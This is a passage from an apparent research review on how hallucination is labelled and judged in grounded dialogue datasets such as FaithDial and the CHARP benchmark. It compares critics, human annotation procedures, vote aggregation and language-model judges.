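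A likely reason is that the critic learned to recognise a style of writing. All of its bad examples came from the original writers and most of its good ones came from FaithDial's editors, so chatty replies about the speaker's own life were usually bad examples, and careful paraphrases by a self-described bot were usually good ones. Models trained on FaithDial write like its editors, so the critic may accept their replies even when a detail is wrong. Another possibility is that these models make subtler mistakes than the original writers did, of a kind the critic rarely saw in training.

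The critic's labels must capture more than style. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, matched 81.6% of the labels in the critic's test set, although it was not trained on FaithDial. The critic reached 86.5% on the same test set, but only 71.6% on BEGIN. Label errors in BEGIN may explain some of that drop. Researchers could test how much the critic relies on style by giving it the replies without the sources and checking how often it still predicts the expected label.

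The gap is not good evidence that the crowd's labels were wrong. A critic could learn the same shortcut from perfect labels if one group wrote nearly all the good examples and another all the bad ones. Label errors may have made the problem slightly worse, since the critic's training data counted every edited reply as faithful and the validation check found that about one in 18 was not.

### CHARP

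Later models had critic scores so low that hallucination seemed to have almost disappeared. FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.3% after training on FaithDial. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected that such models were restating the source and ignoring the conversation. They blamed annotation artefacts, patterns that annotators leave in a dataset and that a model can exploit without learning the intended task. In FaithDial, a model can often produce an acceptable reply just by paraphrasing the source.

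They first removed parts of the conversation from the input to GODEL, a version of T5 trained on large numbers of dialogues and then on FaithDial. They used BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, to measure how closely its replies matched the wording of the human replies. The score was 15.5 with the whole conversation, 14.3 with only the last message and 13.1 with no conversation. With no conversation, the critic found no hallucinations. These results suggest that the conversation contributed little, but BLEU is a weak test of this. Most of the words in a FaithDial reply come from the source, so a model's reply can match those words without answering the question.

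Ghaddar and colleagues therefore built a test in which the correct reply depends on the conversation. Professional annotators edited 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation set, writing two versions of each (2,160 in total). Each edited source contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In the easy version, the last message is enough to tell which fact is relevant. In the hard version, the model also has to use something said earlier.

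In one example, a speaker says early on that her sister is a baker in France, and later asks where else her sister could work. The easy version of the question includes the phrase "a different country other than France", while the hard version has only "a different country". According to the source, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. The correct reply suggests Germany. FLAN-T5 answered the hard version by describing the bakeries in both countries, which is faithful to the source but does not answer the question.

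Annotators sorted the models' replies into seven categories. The table gives the percentages for the easy and hard versions, in that order. The first three models were trained on FaithDial, and the other three were given only three examples in their instructions.

| Type of reply | FLAN-T5 | GODEL | Llama-2-7B, trained | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Mixtral | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23 / 10 | 21 / 13 | 36 / 27 | 26 / 13 | 71 / 64 | 66 / 56 |
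| Answers, but adds information | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 37 | 18 / 14 | 18 / 13 |
| Repeats the whole source | 49 / 49 | 34 / 36 | 32 / 35 | 12 / 9 | 4 / 7 | 3 / 6 |
| Claims ignorance, though the source has the answer | 3 / 14 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| Gives only the irrelevant fact | 20 / 20 | 32 / 31 | 20 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Combines the facts wrongly | 4 / 7 | 6 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 7 / 9 | 4 / 9 | 5 / 9 |
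| Wrong in another way, including severe hallucination | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 21 / 32 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 12 |

The models trained on FaithDial almost never added outside information, but most of their replies were still wrong. The critic did not detect this. Only 13% of GODEL's replies to the hard version were correct, yet the critic flagged just 0.6% of them. It flagged 16.0% of the correct replies that the annotators had written. The critic compares a reply only with the source, so it can flag a suggestion as unsupported even when the suggestion makes sense because of the conversation.

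Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account. Their best evidence comes from comparing the trained and prompted versions of Llama-2-7B. The trained version repeated the whole source or gave only the irrelevant fact in over half of its replies, compared with about a tenth for the prompted version. But the trained version also gave more correct replies, because the prompted one so often added information. If those additions are not counted as errors, the prompted version answered 60% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, against 36% and 27% for the trained version. Training on FaithDial therefore reduced invention but also made the model answer the question less often.

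The failures on the easy version suggest that forgetting earlier messages was not the main problem. FLAN-T5 answered only 23% of these questions correctly, although the last message contained everything it needed. Ghaddar and colleagues included the easy version as a control, and say that poor results on it suggest the test differs from the models' training task. It does differ, because they planted a distracting fact in every source. Training on sources without such distractors gives a model little practice in choosing between facts.

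False claims of ignorance rose from 3% to 14% for FLAN-T5, an increase that is easier to trace to FaithDial's rule about admitting ignorance. A model that overlooks an earlier message may treat the source as irrelevant and produce the kind of reply the rule required.

The study includes no model trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, so it cannot show whether the rewriting caused these habits. Any dataset that always supplies a suitable sentence might teach a model to repeat it. Training the same model separately on the original and rewritten versions of the same conversations, and testing both results on CHARP, would distinguish between the two explanations.

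### Newer models

Mixtral and ChatGPT did much better on CHARP without any training on FaithDial, but both are now old models. They scored poorly on ordinary FaithDial conversations, where the critic flagged 29.1% of Mixtral's replies and 55.2% of ChatGPT's. Ghaddar and colleagues call these rates misleadingly high, because their annotators noticed that both models often paraphrased the source. On CHARP, the critic flagged about 22% of ChatGPT's replies, close to the 24% or 25% that people put in the two categories for added information and other errors. The totals could match even if the critic flagged the wrong replies, since it also rejected many correct ones.

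Results for newer open models depend even more on the judge. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* reports two automatic measures for replies on FaithDial. One is the critic's average score, where 100 means complete confidence that a reply is faithful. The other is the share of replies accepted by HalluJudge, a model trained on HalluDial, a dataset labelled largely by GPT-4.

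| Model | Average critic score | Accepted by HalluJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 92.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.6 | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.0 | 91.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8 | 89.8% |

The critic and HalluJudge clearly disagree, although an average score can't be compared directly with a share of replies. Mistral's replies averaged 21.8, so at most 43.6% of them can have scored 50 or more. If 50 is the pass mark, the two judges gave opposite verdicts on at least 46% of the replies.

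The instructions may have lowered the critic's scores. Two of the three example replies the researchers gave the models express personal tastes, one of them beginning "I love taking showers!" A model that followed these examples would produce the kind of remark FaithDial's editors had removed. The researchers also asked people to compare replies, but did not count how many were hallucinated.

The choice of judge also affects how large an improvement appears. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* tested Dream-7B, a small model that refines a whole reply in several passes. On the full FaithDial test set, the critic flagged 85.9% of the model's replies before the researchers adjusted its weights to suppress hallucination, and 75.4% afterward. In another of the paper's comparisons, the critic's figure fell from 92% to 74%, while the figure from a judge based on Claude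 Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 50%.

Dream-7B is too small and specialised to represent the leading models of 2026. No published study seems to report how often people find hallucinations in those models' replies to FaithDial or Wizard of Wikipedia conversations.

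## Which procedures give more reliable labels?

Training judges and correcting their mistakes has the best record of producing reliable labels, although nobody seems to have tested which part of the training improves them. Collecting more votes helps only to the extent that judges make different mistakes. Language models can flag doubtful labels for experts to check, which catches some errors that voting misses, but the evidence so far doesn't support replacing human judges of dialogue with models.

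### Screening and coaching

For their 2022 audit, Dziri and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States and Canada who correctly answered 14 questions about the labels and speech acts. These workers then did a pilot round of about 50 tasks. The main work came in batches of about 400 tasks, and the researchers checked answers every day and corrected or removed workers who repeatedly made mistakes. They paid $18 to $20 an hour and ended up with four workers for the 4,000 replies.

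The routine for FaithDial was similar but longer. Workers had to answer 20 questions, then do a pilot of about 60 tasks and several more trial rounds over months. A linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker every day. Ten workers remained, earning $1.70 per task at about ten tasks an hour. The best also got a bonus of $35 to $40 per 100 tasks, worth roughly another $4 an hour.

Dziri and colleagues don't report how many people took either test, but a study of summaries shows that screening can eliminate most candidates. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers, all with long records and approval rates of at least 99%. The workers judged summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness. An attention check eliminated 62 of them, and only 26 passed the test with no more than one mistake. Of those, 12 finished a longer task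 that took about an hour.

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per recruit. It was this cheap because workers earned only about $2 an hour on the test. At $18 an hour, the same two tasks would have cost roughly $250 per recruit.

The 12 recruits agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same longer task. But they matched expert judgments less well than Zhang and colleagues had expected, and Zhang and colleagues recommend further training in correctness. The screening selected careful, persistent people but didn't include the continuing feedback that Dziri and colleagues gave.

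Researchers can also screen workers for agreement with their own judgments. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), workers judged the faithfulness of news summaries in three qualifying rounds, and those whose answers differed too much from the researchers' were removed. Sixteen people passed all three rounds and earned $20 an hour. This method should produce consistent labels, but if the researchers are too strict or too lenient, it will select workers with the same bias.

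The main evidence for screening and coaching is that trained workers agree with each other far more than open crowds do. In a check on FaithDial, three new workers labelled 500 replies, and their majority vote matched the existing labels with an F1 score of 90%. This adds some support, since the procedure gave similar results with different workers, at least when the same researchers ran it.

### Is a group of four still a crowd?

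The audit's four workers labelled about 1,000 replies each, and FaithDial's ten handled about 2,500 each. After so much testing and correction, these groups were more like small teams of employees than crowds. People learn from practice and feedback, so this is no reason to distrust individual labels. But one unusually strict worker in a group of four affects a quarter of the labels, while the same worker would hardly affect the total in a large crowd.

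Suppose, for example, that trained workers differ in how readily they flag replies, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in the share they flag. The average for four randomly chosen workers would then have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the average for ten would have a margin of about 5. Having the same workers label more replies would not reduce either margin.

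The audit's margin of error from sampling replies was only 1.4 points, so the choice of workers could easily have been the larger source of uncertainty. That choice may also explain part of the 12-point gap between the crowd workers and the linguistics students. Researchers could show how serious the problem is, with very little extra work, by reporting each worker's flagging rate.

### Asking one question at a time

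In the AIS procedure, annotators first decide whether a reply is understandable without seeing its source. They then see the source and judge whether it supports the reply. Rashkin and colleagues say it is crucial to hide the source at first, but they report no figures for a version where it is visible from the start, so it is unclear how much this step helps.

Rashkin and colleagues used nine annotators in Hyderabad, India, who had no background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common misunderstandings, then revised the instructions. They later inspected more ratings and settled difficult cases that the annotators had collected.

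Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied with the kind of text:

| Texts | Is it understandable? | Does the source support all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Answers to QReCC questions | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Table descriptions (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Agreement on support was lowest for news summaries, where annotators had the most to read. Individual annotators' judgments of whether a summary was understandable agreed with the experts' no more than chance would predict (alpha −0.04), so hiding the source did not make annotators as strict as the experts.

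A project lead from the annotation team reviewed about 4% of the conversational ratings and approved 99% of those, far more than the 78% that matched the expert consensus on support. This gap suggests that a team checking its own work can overlook errors its members share.

A conversational rating took just over six minutes in the pilot, including the written justification, a little over two minutes when the main work began, and 73 seconds by the end. At that final speed, the five ratings each reply received take about six minutes of paid time. At $18 an hour, labelling 4,000 replies would cost about $7,300 in wages, compared with $1,500 for one rating each.

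### Combining several votes

Whether the extra ratings are worth paying for depends on how researchers combine them. Suppose three judges each catch 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 20% of faithful replies, and that they make their mistakes independently. If *d* is the share that one judge flags, the share that a majority flags is

3*d*²(1 − *d*) + *d*³

and the share that at least one judge flags is

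1 − (1 − *d*)³

Setting *d* to 0.6 gives the hallucinations caught, and setting it to 0.2 gives the false alarms. The last two columns show how many labels per 1,000 replies would be wrong if 62% of the replies were hallucinated, as in the students' sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, or if 14% were, as in the chatbot replies that Santhanam and colleagues tested.

| Rule | Hallucinations caught | Faithful replies flagged | Wrong labels if 62% are hallucinated | Wrong labels if 14% are hallucinated |
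|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 60% | 20% | 324 | 228 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 10% | 258 | 139 |
| Any flag counts | 94% | 49% | 225 | 429 |
| All three must flag | 22% | 1% | 489 | 117 |

Majority voting halves the false alarms but catches few additional hallucinations. Labeling a reply as hallucinated if it gets any flag works well when most replies are hallucinated, but badly when few are. Requiring all three flags gives the fewest wrong labels for the better chatbot, but only because it labels almost no replies as hallucinated. It would miss 110 of the 140 hallucinations, which would make the labels useless for testing a detector.

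These calculations don't hold when judges share blind spots. Suppose a quarter of the hallucinations are true facts missing from the source, which no judge notices, and each judge catches 80% of the rest. Each judge still catches 60% overall, but counting a flag from any judge catches 74% instead of 94%. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 75%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect for language models. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one text entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For the main test, Kohli used 1,000 pairs of texts, each with labels from 100 people, and took the most common human label as correct. The number of independent votes to which *k* judges are equivalent is

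*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes.

A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

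Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation. The nine models were also worth only about two votes when choosing the better of two responses, though accuracy on that task doesn't depend on the same three labels.

### Giving careful judges more weight

A majority vote gives careless and careful judges equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each judge is without knowing any correct answers. Their method starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to judges it estimates to be more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing much.

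For a yes-or-no label, let *h* be the share of replies that are hallucinated. Judge *j* flags a share *d*ⱼ of the hallucinated replies and *f*ⱼ of the faithful ones. Before any judgments, the odds that a reply is hallucinated are *h* / (1 − *h*). A flag from judge *j* multiplies the odds by *d*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ, and a decision not to flag multiplies them by (1 − *d*ⱼ) / (1 − *f*ⱼ).

For example, suppose half the replies are hallucinated. A careful judge, who catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of faithful replies, flags one of them. Two careless judges, who catch 30% and wrongly flag 20%, let it pass. The odds are then

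1 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.70 / 0.80)² ≈ 13.8

which means a 93% probability that the reply is hallucinated. A simple majority would have called it faithful.

The method needs enough labels from each judge to estimate that judge's error rates, and it assumes that judges' mistakes are independent given the true label. If most judges accept true statements that are missing from the source, the method will treat their labels as correct and rate the judges who reject such statements as unreliable, even though they are the ones following the rules.

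The assumption that annotators make errors independently is especially doubtful for language models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that weighted voting is the best possible rule when errors are independent, but that models often share training data, designs and prompts. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and another form of weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

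### Labelling each sentence

Chen and colleagues combined several of these procedures to build TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that three language models generated from supplied documents. Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The supplementary label was for remarks irrelevant to the question.

In the first round, which covered a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. This saves money by reserving extra votes for disputed sentences. For the rest of the data, the researchers used Dawid and Skene's method to find and remove several weak annotators, then collected three votes on each item.

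An answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences. In one example, the source says that the Battle of Gettysburg had the most casualties of the American Civil War. The answer gives the correct date and place but counts as unfaithful as a whole because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number missing from the source.

Labelling by sentence makes such a detail harder to overlook, but the strictest-label rule increases false alarms. If annotators wrongly flag 5% of supported sentences, about 14% of fully supported three-sentence answers will be labelled unfaithful. Dialogue replies are usually shorter, so both the benefit and the risk should be smaller.

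After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, agreeing pairs would be right at least 92% of the time, so the annotators probably found some of the same sentences difficult. The first round accepted a label as soon as the first two people agreed. If accuracy stayed the same, about one in nine of those labels would be wrong.

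Agreement on items with three independent votes was only moderate (kappa 0.46), even after the training. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the long sources, which averaged over 9,000 characters. The same routine might give better results on Wizard of Wikipedia, where each source is one sentence.

### Highlighting evidence and flagging doubtful labels

Ding and colleagues found that when sources were long, annotators spent more time looking for evidence than on anything else. Their annotation tool for summaries therefore used a language model's internal signals to highlight the parts of the source that seemed most relevant to the selected sentence. They don't report how much time this saved or whether it made the labels more accurate.

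Highlighting could also mislead annotators who stop reading at the end of a highlighted passage. Chen and colleagues warned their annotators not to rely only on highlighted text, because it might omit important information. Highlighting helps little when the source is a single sentence.

Ding and colleagues also required annotators to pass a quiz on difficult cases and answer intermediate questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence. The tool blocked any final label that conflicted with those answers. Annotators who called a sentence unfaithful had to give evidence and explain their reasoning, which makes a label much easier for others to check.

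After a second person reviewed the labels, five language models also judged the sentences. Ding and colleagues flagged a label if even one model disagreed with it, and the annotators then reconsidered it. They adapted the procedure from Seo and colleagues but dropped its second group of models, which also screened out some real errors.

This use of "any flag counts" makes more sense than using it to decide labels, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. In the earlier example with 14% hallucinated replies, three judges would send 551 of every 1,000 replies to an expert. If the expert made no mistakes, only 9 wrong labels would remain, all of them hallucinations that no judge flagged, compared with 139 wrong labels after a majority vote. However, the expert would still have to review more than half of the replies.

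The review by Ding and colleagues also left out the model check for sentences already labelled as ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge. For the other sentences, annotators reconsidered their own team's labels after a model's output had conflicted with them, which may have influenced their decisions, whereas the experts in the BEGIN audit worked blind. In their acknowledgements, Ding and colleagues thank a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors, so a careful outside reader was still useful.

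This kind of checking also favours the models that do it, as in the BEGIN audit. GPT-5 was one of the five models that flagged labels, and Ding and colleagues then measured its accuracy against the corrected labels.

### Can models do the judging?

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) provides the closest evidence from dialogue, using 800 exchanges between real users and chatbots. Three annotators labelled half of the conversations independently (kappa 0.59), and one of them labelled the rest. The best of six open models, Qwen-3-32B, caught 65% of the hallucinations, and 63% of its flags were correct. Ren and colleagues also tried three majority votes among models, but none had a better F1 score than Qwen-3-32B, probably because the models made similar mistakes.

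This task differed from judging grounded dialogue. The conversations had no source text, so the models had to rely on their own knowledge, and the label also covered answers that ignored the question or contradicted themselves. Judging a response against a one-sentence source should be easier. The models were also small by current standards.

Models still make many mistakes when they have a source. On TRIVIA+, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human labels on 75% of answers. It caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong. Its F1 score was about 0.72 for sources of up to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the human annotators, who also found long sources difficult.

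Chen and colleagues also showed that testing one model against another model's labels can be misleading. They gave the Claude judge three worked examples, and it had an F1 score of 0.93 against labels that a language model had produced with nearly the same prompt, but only 0.69 against the human labels.

GPT-5 did somewhat better on the summaries from Ding and colleagues, catching 71% of the clearly unfaithful sentences, with 70% of its flags correct. It was more useful for identifying easy cases. With access to saved web pages, it labelled over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. Researchers could accept those labels and have people read only the rest, but at those rates the readers would never see up to about 15% of the hallucinated sentences.

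For dialogue, a model judge also needs a clear rule about personal remarks. The prompt for the Claude judge in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* allows "pure conversational filler with no factual content" and forbids invented details, but it doesn't mention opinions or experiences, so a remark like "I absolutely love to surf" could fall under either rule. The prompt also counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so the hallucination rate includes badly written replies as well as unfaithful ones.

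Most of the models in these tests are at least a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 may well judge more accurately. To find out, researchers would need dialogue replies that trained people had labelled without help from any model, settling their disagreements one at a time. These replies should include some with true but unsupported facts, which people and models may both accept as faithful.
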